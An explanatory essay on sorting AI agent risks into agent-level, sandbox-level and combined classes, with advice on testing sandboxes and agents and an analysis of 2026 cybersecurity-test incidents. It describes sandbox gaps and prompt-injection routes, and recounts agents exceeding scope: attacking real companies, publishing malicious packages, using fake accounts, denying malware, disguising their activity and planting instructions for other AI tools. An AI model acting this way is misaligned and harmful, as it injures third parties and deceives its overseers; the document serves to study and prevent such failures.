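# Agent-level and sandbox-level risks of AI agents: how to sort them and what to test

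## Agents, tools and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called the harness, that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions it requests. The model itself only produces text. The harness gives it a prompt and a set of tools for actions such as running a command, reading a web page or sending a message. When the model's text contains a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, the harness executes it and returns the result to the model as more text. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer or the harness stops it.

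The model is only one part of what an operator deploys. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes a model from a system and notes that one model can underpin many systems with different risk profiles. A model that drafts letters in a chat window poses fairly little risk. If the operator connects the same model to a command line and the company's mail server, the worst case is more serious.

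An agent can do harm because the operator gave it enough access to do so, or because the environment it runs in allows something the operator meant to block. That environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated space in which the agent's tool calls run. Following a single tool call from start to finish is the quickest way to see where the agent stops and the sandbox starts.

### One tool call, there and back

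The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) open-sourced a framework named Inspect in May 2024. Inspect is for testing models rather than serving customers, but its documentation is unusually explicit about what runs where. The documentation page *Sandboxing* describes a toy test in which a container (a packaged and partly isolated slice of a Linux machine) holds a file named bar.txt, and the model must say whether the current directory contains a file with that name. The model's only tool lists the files in a directory.

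1. The model writes a request that names the tool and the directory. At this point nothing has happened except text.
2. Inspect reads the request and calls the matching Python function. This function runs in the same process as the rest of the test, outside the sandbox.
3. One line of the function sends a command, the Linux instruction for listing files, into the container. The command runs there.
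4. The container returns the listing, or an error message if the command failed, and the function hands it to Inspect.
5. Inspect adds the text to the conversation. The model reads it and answers, and a scoring function checks whether the answer includes "Yes".

Only the command in step 3 runs inside the sandbox. AISI's documentation stresses that setting up a sandbox does not move the tools into it. A tool whose code never uses the sandbox interface runs with whatever access the evaluator's own process has. If the evaluator switches off the container's network, Inspect's web search tool still works, because it does not go through the container. AISI's *Standard Tools* lists a code execution tool that runs on the model provider's infrastructure, where the evaluator's network rules do not apply. *Isolation Levels*, the guide to a platform on which the evaluation organisation METR runs Inspect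 tests, tells users to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. Someone who checks only the container's settings will therefore underestimate what the agent can reach.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as one reason to keep the model outside the sandbox. Inspect issues every command from outside, so whatever happens inside starts with a command Inspect sent. Keeping the model outside also protects credentials. In METR's version, a trusted process outside the sandbox makes all the calls to the model, and the credentials for those calls stay out of the environment the agent can access. The separation is still vulnerable because output has to leave the sandbox. AISI says a sandboxed agent could one day use injection attacks to reach Inspect's own Python code, and that it is still considering how to deal with this.

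Agent products used outside testing have a similar layout but leave more to the user. In the agent software OpenClaw, the central process always stays on the user's machine and only tool execution moves into a sandbox. The sandbox is off by default, and the user can exempt particular tools from it. According to University of Cambridge guidance on sandboxes for coding agents, a sandboxed agent can work on the project's files and use the network as far as the current policy allows. It cannot see the user's other files, other programs running on the machine, or secrets the user has not passed in.

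### Some terms for the boundary

The *host* is the machine that runs the sandbox, and *egress* is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. An *allowlist* is a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else refused. METR's guide has a typical one with two entries, both sites for downloading Python packages. A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves to another system who is making a request. Any program that holds a credential, including an agent, can use the rights that go with it.

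A *safety classifier* is a filter that blocks dangerous material in a model's inputs or outputs. Developers usually ship their models with several. Classifiers restrict what the model does but don't affect how well the sandbox contains it. Developers sometimes let trusted testers switch classifiers off to see what a model can do without them, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes in its account of a cybersecurity test that went wrong in July 2026.

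### Declared and enforced access

Declared access is what the operator specifies the agent can reach and do. Enforced access is what the agent can actually reach and do, regardless of the specification or the prompt. Most people assume the two match, but they can diverge without anyone noticing.

If an evaluator uses Inspect without writing any container settings, Inspect generates a settings file with the network switched off. If the evaluator later writes a settings file, for example to give the container more memory, it completely replaces the generated one, as AISI's documentation warns. Unless the new file also switches off the network, Docker, the container software, uses its own default, which allows outbound internet access. The evaluator's specification and prompt still contain the words "no internet", but no error appears because the software is working as designed.

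Telling a model in its prompt that it has no internet access does not disconnect the machine it runs on. If the machine is connected, the prompt only misleads the model about its environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents that arose from this mismatch.

Enforced access can also be narrower than declared access. On METR's platform, at the stricter of its two isolation levels, the evaluator's list of permitted sites overrides the task's own list, and any site the evaluator forgot is blocked without a warning. The agent's connections to that site then fail, which wastes a run but doesn't leak anything. The security problem is enforced access that goes beyond what the operator declared.

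An agent's declared access also differs from how the operator wants the agent to use it, and a sandbox cannot enforce a limit that nobody has specified. In the July test, AISI intended its agents to attack only a simulated network, and gave them live internet access so that they could download tools. The prompt named the networks in scope, but by OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet connection.

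### Agent-level, sandbox-level and combined risk

An agent-level risk is a risk of harm that remains when the sandbox works exactly as specified, because the agent's declared access is enough to cause that harm. Suppose an AI office assistant is allowed to read a shared folder and send email. A user asks it to forward the salary review to Anna, and it picks the wrong Anna from the address book. The assistant sends a private file to a stranger, even though the mail server, the folder permissions and the sandbox all work as configured.

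A sandbox-level risk is a risk of harm that arises only if enforced access exceeds declared access, whether through a flaw, a misconfiguration or an attack. Suppose a hosting company runs one container per customer, and a set-up mistake puts one customer's files in another customer's container. An agent in the second container is asked to summarise everything in its working folder, and its summary includes the first customer's data. The agent is hard to fault, because a ten-line script with the same instruction would have leaked the same files.

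A combined risk is a sandbox-level risk that causes harm only if the agent seeks out or uses the gap in the sandbox. For example, network rules meant to allow a single package site might mistakenly leave a second route open. An agent that stops at the first refused connection never finds that route, but one that keeps trying alternatives finds and uses it. The chance of harm is roughly the chance that a gap exists multiplied by the chance that the agent uses it. The second factor depends partly on ability and partly on what researchers call propensity, meaning how often a model takes an action when it could. Reducing either factor to near zero is enough in principle, but operators rarely know either one well, so it makes sense to work on both.

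No standard appears to fix the terms "agent-level" and "sandbox-level", and the definitions above are working ones. Other writers cut the same territory differently.

### Two published schemes that cut elsewhere

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by where the harmfulness first appears. It uses this scheme to generate training data for a guard model, which watches an agent and blocks unsafe steps before they happen. User-originated risks begin with a person who wants something harmful. Environment-originated risks begin with material the agent reads. The main case is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page to redirect the agent. Agent-originated risks can arise without anyone intending harm, for example when the agent acts on a wrong assumption or treats a narrow request as a broad one.

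The word "environment" is easy to misread here, because Xiong and colleagues use it for content, not for the container in which commands run. Their training examples use a simulator to make up each tool's reply instead of running real tools, so there is no boundary that could fail, and their scheme has no category for boundary failures.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies risks along two axes. The entry is the source or condition from which the unsafe influence reaches the agent: the user, untrusted content, a compromised tool, contaminated memory, or the agent's own failings with no attacker involved. The impact has seven categories, ranging from damaged files to unauthorised payments. The paper builds 496 test tasks on this grid, 55 of them with no attacker, and its agents work with real tools. Sandbox escape is one impact among many, in the same category as privilege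 escalation and switching off defences.

The table classifies the three examples above and a variant of the email case under each scheme. The classifications under the two published schemes are interpretations of their categories.

| Case | Level | Origin, after Xiong and colleagues | Entry and impact, after Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email agent sends a private file to the wrong person by mistake | Agent | Agent | Agent's own failing; data security |
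| The same agent sends the file because a message it read told it to | Agent | Environment | Untrusted content; data security |
| A container exposes another customer's files | Sandbox | No category | No clear entry; data security |
| An agent looks for and uses a gap in its network rules | Combined | Agent | Agent's own failing; privilege and system control |

Li and colleagues make the fair complaint that many lists of agent risks mix causes with consequences, for example by treating prompt injection and system damage as alternatives. I think the agent and sandbox split avoids this problem, as does any scheme built this way, because it sorts risks by a single condition, which is whether the harm needs enforced access to exceed declared access. Combined risk is a subset of sandbox-level risk rather than an alternative to it. The split does not show who attacked or how bad the damage was,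 so an operator who needs to know those things can also use the grid of Li and colleagues.

### Why the split matters in practice

The two email cases in the table have different causes, but the people who chose the model, wrote the prompt and allowed the agent to send mail unsupervised can address both. Whoever runs the infrastructure, often another team and sometimes another company, is responsible for the container case.

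Testing the agent also differs from testing the sandbox. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so a test of the agent has to repeat the task and count how often the agent misbehaves. In AISI's July test, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, so a single run would most likely have shown nothing wrong. A first check of the sandbox doesn't need a model. A short script inside the container can test whether it can connect to an address that should be out of bounds.

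A remedy for one kind of risk can leave the other untouched. METR writes in its guide, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." No agent escaped the sandbox in AISI's case, so stronger isolation would not have helped. AISI has since decided to grant less internet access from the start and to watch its tests as they run. In Anthropic's case, the test environment had a path to the internet that should not have been there. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, while granting that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had known that the route was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before the tests began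 among the precautions it missed.

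## How to sort a risk

To sort a risk, the operator starts with a possible harm and works back to the access that would allow it. They list what could be harmed, write out the chain of events from a tool call to the harm, mark whether each link is declared access, and ask two questions about the chain. The questions and their formula are working tools, not a published standard.

### From the harm back to the tool call

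*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a case that makes a good exercise. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the case, a company uses an agent to install software patches on its devices and gives it broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

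The company's list of possible harms should include the loss of those logs, since investigators would want them after an attack. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for agent safety, lists ten categories of consequence that can serve as a checklist: privacy, money, system security, physical health, psychological harm, reputation and relationships, the information ecosystem, public services, fairness, and lost function or opportunity. For most agents, only a few will apply.

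Harm to outsiders is easy to leave out of a list of risks. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. A list that covered only risks to the user and the gym would have left out the harm to that customer.

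The next step is to write the chain. For the patching agent it has five links:

1. The insider sends the request through the agent's normal channel.
2. The model writes a tool call that deletes the log files.
3. The harness runs the command with the agent's own permissions.
4. The file system accepts the deletion, because the agent can write almost anywhere.
5. The logs disappear before anyone intervenes.

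The operator should note where each link runs and whose authority it uses. Location matters because many agent products sandbox only their command-line tool. File-editing tools, search tools and start-up scripts often run outside the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*.

Authority matters because an agent can have rights that don't appear in its list of tools. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the credentials, network access and system privileges that an agent inherits from the environment it runs in. Someone who builds the chain from the tool list alone will miss these.

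### Marking each link

A link is declared access if the specification lists the destination, data or action, including under a broad grant such as "any website". Any other link is undeclared, even if the operator just forgot to list it. Otherwise, every oversight would count as permission.

The specification also has to be separate from the configuration. If the configuration file doubled as the specification, any access that a mistyped network rule let through would count as declared, and enforced access could never exceed declared access. Writing the specification before testing helps prevent people from adjusting it to fit the results.

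Marking the links shows only what the operator declared, so finding out what the system enforces usually requires testing it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes 13 experiments on command-line coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in fresh containers with no route to the internet. The experiments prioritize questions that cannot be settled from documentation, such as whether a boundary is enforced by code or only written in a prompt.

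In the patching case, every link is declared because the company granted write access across the file system. If the company had written that the log folder was off limits, the fourth link would be undeclared, and the same deletion would belong to a different class of risk.

### Two questions and four answers

The as-specified question is whether the harm would still be possible if the sandbox worked as specified. For a given chain, the answer is yes if every link is declared and no if any link is undeclared. Several chains can lead to the same harm, so the operator should sort each one separately.

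The hostile-program question is whether the boundary would hold if the agent were replaced by a hostile program that tries everything it can and has no training to behave well. The boundary holds if it keeps the program within its declared access, even if the program does harm there. In the patching case, a hostile program could delete logs without crossing the boundary, because the company put the logs inside it. The boundary includes the container, file permissions, network rules, the limits on a credential and the checks in the harness.

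An operator can usually answer the as-specified question by reading the specification. The hostile-program question needs a test, and the safe answer is no until someone has run one.

| Harm possible if the sandbox works as specified? | Boundary holds against a hostile program? | Class | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Agent-level | Narrow the access or require approval, then measure how often the agent takes the harmful action |
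| Yes | No | Agent-level, plus a separate sandbox-level risk | Record two risks, and close the gap before testing the agent |
| No | No | Sandbox-level, or combined if the harm needs an agent that seeks out or uses the gap | Close the gap and confirm the repair with a script |
| No | Yes | Contained | Keep the test record, and repeat the test when the sandbox, tools or credentials change |

When both risks are present, it is safer to fix the sandbox before testing the agent, because the agent test may need hundreds of runs and each run in a leaky sandbox could do real damage. The "contained" label is only as reliable as the hostile program used to test the sandbox. A script that tries three obvious escape routes provides little evidence about a fourth.

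Among published schemes, *ASEval* (2026), a system for automated security testing of agents, comes closest to this split. It has separate classes for breaches of the boundaries on an agent, corruption of stored state that shapes the agent's later decisions, and direct harm through tools. The class for stored state includes both agent-level and sandbox-level risks. If an operator lets an agent write to its own memory file and the agent saves a false fact there, the risk is agent-level. If the agent alters a settings file that should have been out of its reach, the risk is sandbox-level or combined.

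### A formula for choosing the test

Three things have to happen before a chain ends in harm. The agent takes the action, its access lets the action through, and nobody and nothing stops it in time. Multiplying the probabilities gives:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(access permits it, given an attempt) × P(not stopped in time, given both)

An attempt need not be intentional, so an assistant that emails the wrong Anna counts as having made one. The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying figures from separate tests may not give the correct overall probability.

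*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) makes a similar separation without the probabilities, distinguishing nine types of authority over an automated action. The power to propose an action does not imply permission to take it, and permission does not guarantee that the action will happen.

For an agent-level risk, the access term is close to 1 because the operator granted the access. It may be slightly lower, since commands sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. Testers therefore have to estimate how often the agent makes the attempt and how often something stops it.

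Goel measured attempts on a small scale by building an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools and running four scenarios ten times each without defences. One scenario tested whether the agent would use the command line for a task that needed only file access, and the agent went beyond the task's scope in four of the ten runs. It did something unsafe in nine of ten runs with instructions planted in repository files, and in every run of the two scenarios that exposed secrets to commands or pipeline scripts. These results show that unsafe behaviour occurs readily in this set-up. They are weak estimates of how often it occurs elsewhere, because Goel designed the scenarios to bring the risks out and ran each one only ten times. For four unsafe runs in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 12% to 74%.

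The stopping term depends on how fast the harm happens. Deleting a log takes a moment, so an alert afterwards comes too late unless there is a copy. Asking a person to approve the command first can work, but NVIDIA warns that users who face constant requests get into the habit of approving them without reading. An approval step alone therefore doesn't justify setting this term to zero.

For a sandbox-level risk, the tester sets the attempt term to 1 by running a program that is certain to try the forbidden action, then checks whether the access permits it. A hundred agent runs without a breach would not answer that question, because the agent may never have tested the boundary. AISI likewise concluded from its July test that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

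The access term for a known route is usually 0 or 1, because the route is either closed or open. The remaining uncertainty is whether there are routes that nobody has thought to test.

### Harm without misconduct

Some sandbox-level harm comes from agents doing ordinary work. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandbox platform that DeepSeek uses to train and evaluate its agents, and reports three such cases. One agent's search of all the files it could see triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another agent, working on a legitimate security exercise, crashed a kernel by running its attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target machine. A third started a command with endless output, and the platform, which saved the output for later reading, stored tens of gigabytes of it.

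None of these agents set out to damage anything. A test that counts rule-breaking would have found no violations by any of the three, but a hostile program would have exposed the weaknesses quickly. The operator's specification presumably did not allow crashing the machine or filling its storage, so the harm was possible only because enforced access went beyond declared access.

For such cases, the attempt term in the formula is the rate at which normal work includes the damaging command. On a large platform, an agent will eventually run even a rare command. A better-behaved model helps little, because the behaviour was already acceptable. Useful remedies include limits on output and storage, and separate kernels for separate users. DeepSeek's engineers note that their file and network controls are not a general defence against kernel bugs. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it said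 its main concern was agents accidentally damaging infrastructure, ahead of deliberate escape.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, which NVIDIA considers the primary threat to coding agents, is an agent-level risk. Xiong and colleagues file it under the environment, but the injected text is only the reason the agent acts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that prompt injection and other misuse of an agent's privileges share a root cause. The agent uses real authority based on a model's judgement, which may be wrong or manipulated. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* similarly uses "rogue actions" for both a model's own mistakes and actions that hidden instructions cause.

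A risk's category depends on the access the action needs, regardless of where the instruction came from. So if the email assistant sends out a private file because of instructions in a message, the risk is still agent-level. If text on a web page leads a coding agent to try to contact a server that the network rules should block, the risk is combined, because the attempt does harm only if the rules fail.

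A chain can also start inside declared access and end outside it. Suppose the operator lets an agent edit anything in its project folder, which contains a settings file that determines what a program outside the sandbox runs. An injected instruction could make the agent change that file. The risk is combined because the operator declared access to the file but not control over the outside program. NVIDIA recommends blocking agents from writing to such files, without letting the user approve an exception.

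Since a misled agent can misuse whatever lies inside the boundary, sandboxing cannot prevent prompt injection on its own, as Goel points out.

### Credentials that open too much

Sorting a credential risk requires listing every right the credential grants, including those the task never uses, and comparing that list with the specification. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just the requester's. The risk is agent-level if the company specified access to all calendars, and sandbox-level if it specified access to only the requester's calendar but issued a token that opens them all.

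The name "sandbox-level" is a little awkward in the second case, since nothing is wrong with the container, but it still leads to the right test. A script can use the bot's token to try to open a colleague's calendar. This test doesn't need a model.

Inherited credentials are usually a sandbox-level risk. Developers' machines often hold keys to cloud accounts and other services, and according to NVIDIA, sandboxed processes frequently inherit them even when the task does not need them. If the specification does not list a key, the rights it grants are undeclared. The same reasoning applies to permissions that remain in place after they are no longer needed. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check an agent's rights only at start-up. If the operator later withdraws a right and the system still grants it, enforced access exceeds declared access.

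Goel describes a harder case, an assistant that serves a whole company under the company's credentials. An employee who cannot open a document can ask the assistant to fetch it. The risk is agent-level if the company specified that the assistant may read every document for every employee, even if that decision was careless, and sandbox-level if the specification restricts employees to their existing rights. Goel's suggested remedy, a token limited to the rights of the person asking, helps in both cases.

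### Permitted services that reach further than the sandbox

A sandbox may allow connections to only one service, but that service may be able to connect to many others. On DeepSeek's platform, some agents looked for ready-made solutions to their tasks through package services that could fetch code hosted elsewhere. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* treats this as going beyond the information sources intended for the task.

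When a request goes through a permitted service, the operator should trace it to its final destination. A destination that isn't on the allowlist is undeclared, even if a permitted service will fetch material from it. The risk is combined if the harm can happen only if the agent uses the service this way.

The same rule applies to services that act on an agent's behalf. Goel considers a coding agent in a sandboxed container that can start its company's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases software. The pipeline runs with production credentials that the container lacks. If the operator specified that the agent may release software, a bad release is an agent-level risk. If the operator specified that the agent may only run tests, the pipeline's power to release is a gap in the boundary.

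Traffic that bypasses the sandbox is sometimes intentional, however. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a system in which a separate guard checks each proposed action. The sandbox has no route out, so the harness makes any network request the guard approves. This is not an escape, because the designers configured that path. Whether it leads to harm depends on what the guard approves.

### Tools on the provider's servers

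METR advises treating the enabling of a tool that runs on the model provider's own machines as granting network access, and the same approach works for sorting the risk. If the specification includes internet access, harm through the tool is agent-level. If the specification excludes internet access but the tool is enabled anyway, the risk is sandbox-level or combined, even if the container's own rules are perfect.

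A script inside the container cannot detect this problem, because the provider's tool never passes through the container. The tester has to request the tool over the agent's connection to the model and see whether the provider accepts the request.

METR's platform can reject such requests if its operator has turned that restriction on. The restriction follows the isolation setting for the whole run, because all tasks in a run share one access token. Marking a single task as strict tightens that task's container but leaves the provider's tools available to it. The software warns evaluators about this at launch, but an evaluator who misses the warning could easily believe the task is offline.

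### Access granted deliberately but unwisely

In its July test, AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and some of them used it against real people and organisations. By the two questions, this is an agent-level risk because the agents needed only their declared access to cause the harm. Many readers will object that the environment was at fault. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that AISI itself had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI acknowledges that its design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour to some degree.

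The objection is right that people are responsible, because they chose the access and can remove it. But the boundary did what its specification required, so testing the boundary would not have found the fault. A script in the sandbox would have reported a working internet connection, as the specification required, and the test would have passed.

Two other checks could have found it. One is to run the agents with the same access, in a setting where they can't hurt anyone, and see what they do with it. The other is to check whether the task needs that access. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of giving it by default. It had judged the trade-off acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. An agent-level risk therefore needs reassessing whenever the model changes, even if the access stays the same.

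A third class for bad specifications would be reasonable. It would make the operator's share of the blame more visible, but it would need a test for which specifications are bad, and people often disagree about that until something goes wrong. Keeping two classes avoids the dispute as long as nobody reads "agent-level" as "the model's fault". The first action for an agent-level risk is often to reduce the agent's access.

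### What a wrong label costs

Suppose the company with the patching agent treats the lost logs as a sandbox problem. It moves the agent into a stronger virtual machine and hires testers to attack it. The testers fail to break out, so the company approves the fix. The agent can still delete the logs because it still has permission to write to them. The company has paid for isolation it may not have needed, and Goel notes that tighter isolation can also block legitimate work.

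The opposite mistake is to treat a sandbox-level risk as a matter of behaviour, which leaves the flaw in the sandbox unfixed. Suppose a network rule is open by accident. The team adds a warning to the prompt, sees no misuse in 200 runs, and deploys the agent. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that the possible damage follows from an agent's effective capabilities, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of them. The 200 runs tested only one model on one set of tasks. With the rule still open, a new model, a harder task or a prompt injection could lead to misuse.

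Jarmak's review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. The review doesn't estimate how common this is, and Jarmak cautions that the strength of the evidence varies by topic. In one of the book's constructed examples, a coding agent submits its work, but its process dies before recording that it has finished. The scheduling software starts a second attempt, and the company ends up with two copies of the same change. The operator reports that the agent duplicated its work, although no improvement to the model could have prevented the duplication.

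Logs can also lead to the opposite error, in which a tester credits the sandbox with refusals that the harness made. In some of the configurations in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the harness checks an action before passing it on, so a refusal labelled "sandbox" may have come from the harness. Such a refusal isn't evidence that the sandbox is strong, because the action never reached it. If another tool skips the harness's check, the same action will reach a sandbox that hasn't been tested against it.

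With either mistake, the operator runs the wrong test and it passes, so they have no reason to look again. When the class is unclear, it makes sense to start with the script, because a first check of the boundary is much less work than hundreds of agent runs. If the script gets through where the specification forbids it, the boundary has a gap that needs closing, whatever the agent would have done. If the script stays within bounds on every route in the chain, including any through the provider's servers, and the harm is still possible, the operator should test the agent next.

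## Four incidents sorted

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents in cybersecurity tests had attacked or tried to attack real organisations. A year earlier, a coding agent had deleted a business's live database during ordinary work. By the two sorting questions, two of these cases are agent-level and two are combined. Anyone sorting an incident afterwards mostly has to reconstruct the declared access from prompts, settings and later statements, so some disagreement is possible.

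All three tests measured how well models can attack computer systems, so the testers switched off the safety classifiers. AISI and Anthropic used capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data called the flag.

### AISI's open internet connection

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with each agent in a virtual machine cut off from the institute's other systems. The declared access covered the simulated network and the open internet, which AISI expected the agents to use for downloading tools. The enforced access was the same, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

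Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. Most were part of one long effort by an agent running on Claude Mythos 5, and Willison reproduces AISI's diagram of it. The agent searched GitHub for terms related to the exercise, found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the task, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and opened a second account to vouch for the change. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and planned to post the second account's support a few minutes later so that it would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

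A maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no real-world harm, though some of the agents' actions came close to causing it. One outsider became suspicious and ran the code in an isolated environment to see what it did, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. The agent also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. An agent left public notes on GitHub that later agents in the same test found and used.

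This is an agent-level case because every step used access that AISI had granted. The agent used Tor, an anonymity network, to get around some network restrictions, but those were GitHub's, and AISI's own boundary held. Testing an operator's sandbox doesn't measure how well other people's defences will stand up to an agent with internet access.

The difference between models also suggests an agent-level cause. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. All seven had internet access, so access alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is rough, however, because some agents read notes that earlier agents had left, so the runs were not independent.

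AISI's prompts were also faulty in a number of runs, wrongly leading the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. According to Digital Health Insights, the institute cannot yet confirm that the faulty prompts made the behaviour worse. Even if they did, the class would not change, because a misleading prompt makes the agent more likely to attempt something harmful but does not change its access.

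AISI also cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and says the evidence so far is mixed.

AISI will restrict internet access, watch runs live, and check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Digital Health Insights reports that a separate AI model will also check actions before they run, and that AISI is scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behaviour.

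### Anthropic, Irregular and the connection nobody expected

The exercises that Irregular built for Anthropic had the opposite arrangement. The prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the internet accessible. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents across six runs, each involving a different model.

Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real site instead, and broke into it in four runs. It obtained credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data.

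In the exercise, Mythos 5 read a document that told staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering an account took hundreds of actions, including an attempt to find money for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so it was online. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's database.

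The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a company unrelated to the exercise.

In September, Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment based partly on replays. Anthropic restarted each model from points in the recorded run, sometimes after editing the evidence it could see, and counted what it did next. The table compares each model's original conduct with its conduct in the replays.

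| Model | Response to signs that the target was real | What it did | What the replays added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company and assumed it was in scope | Continued in all four runs | Went ahead significantly less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Briefly considered that the internet was real, then called it a simulation | Continued until the session timed out | Indirect evidence changed what it wrote but not what it did, while a flat statement stopped the original upload |
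| Internal research model | Tested the question, decided it was in a replica, and later recognised a real company | Stopped | Stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays |

The July report presented the last row as somewhat reassuring because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop. Anthropic called this pattern consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but asked for more testing. The replays make that reading hard to defend. On most of the other paths from the same point, the research model carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck. But when the researchers added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay soon after its target disappeared.

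The results for Mythos 5 are the most worrying. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it then reasoned that the internet was not real. Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, just as the model was about to commit to its plan, the researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays. The original upload stopped completely only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, and even then the model looked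 for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and relied heavily on AI graders. Each replay started partway through a run, so some of the bad behaviour may have been the model continuing what it had already begun. METR has signed an agreement to investigate independently.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that run in the same depth.

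The Irregular incidents are combined cases. The declared access excluded the internet but the enforced access included it, so the harm could not have happened if the sandbox had worked as specified. The harm also required an agent that looked for alternatives. A simple script told to attack one simulated machine would have reported a failed connection and stopped when that machine became unavailable.

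The gap took several forms. Opus 4.7 had a direct internet connection from its container. Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it internet access, and the research model reached the internet through its target machines. A connection test run only from the agent's own container might have caught only the first of these routes.

It is less clear whose specification should count. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had a very similar incident at Irregular, breaking into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company. A source told Axios that the sandbox in these cases had internet access for realism, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If Irregular intended the connection, the case would be agent-level under its specification but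 combined under Anthropic's. Sorting by the narrower specification is safer, because the party that wrote it never accepted the extra risk.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out remedies for both sandbox-level and agent-level risks. Cyber tests should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge is solvable, and use software that ends a run when the agent leaves its scope. To reduce agent-level risk, Anthropic is working to address training environments that reward cheating, which it considers a disproportionately large source of misaligned behaviour.

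Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. This is sensible, since a false claim misled the models here, but an instruction can lose its effect as a run continues. When the researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before one of Mythos 5's next actions, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%, and the original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The replays tested reminders given to a model that had already gone out of scope, so they don't show how well a clear instruction works from the start, but they are a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

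### OpenAI's agents and the package service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the containers had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally so containers would not have to contact public sites. The declared access was to software packages, but flaws in the service, some previously unknown, extended the enforced access to the public internet.

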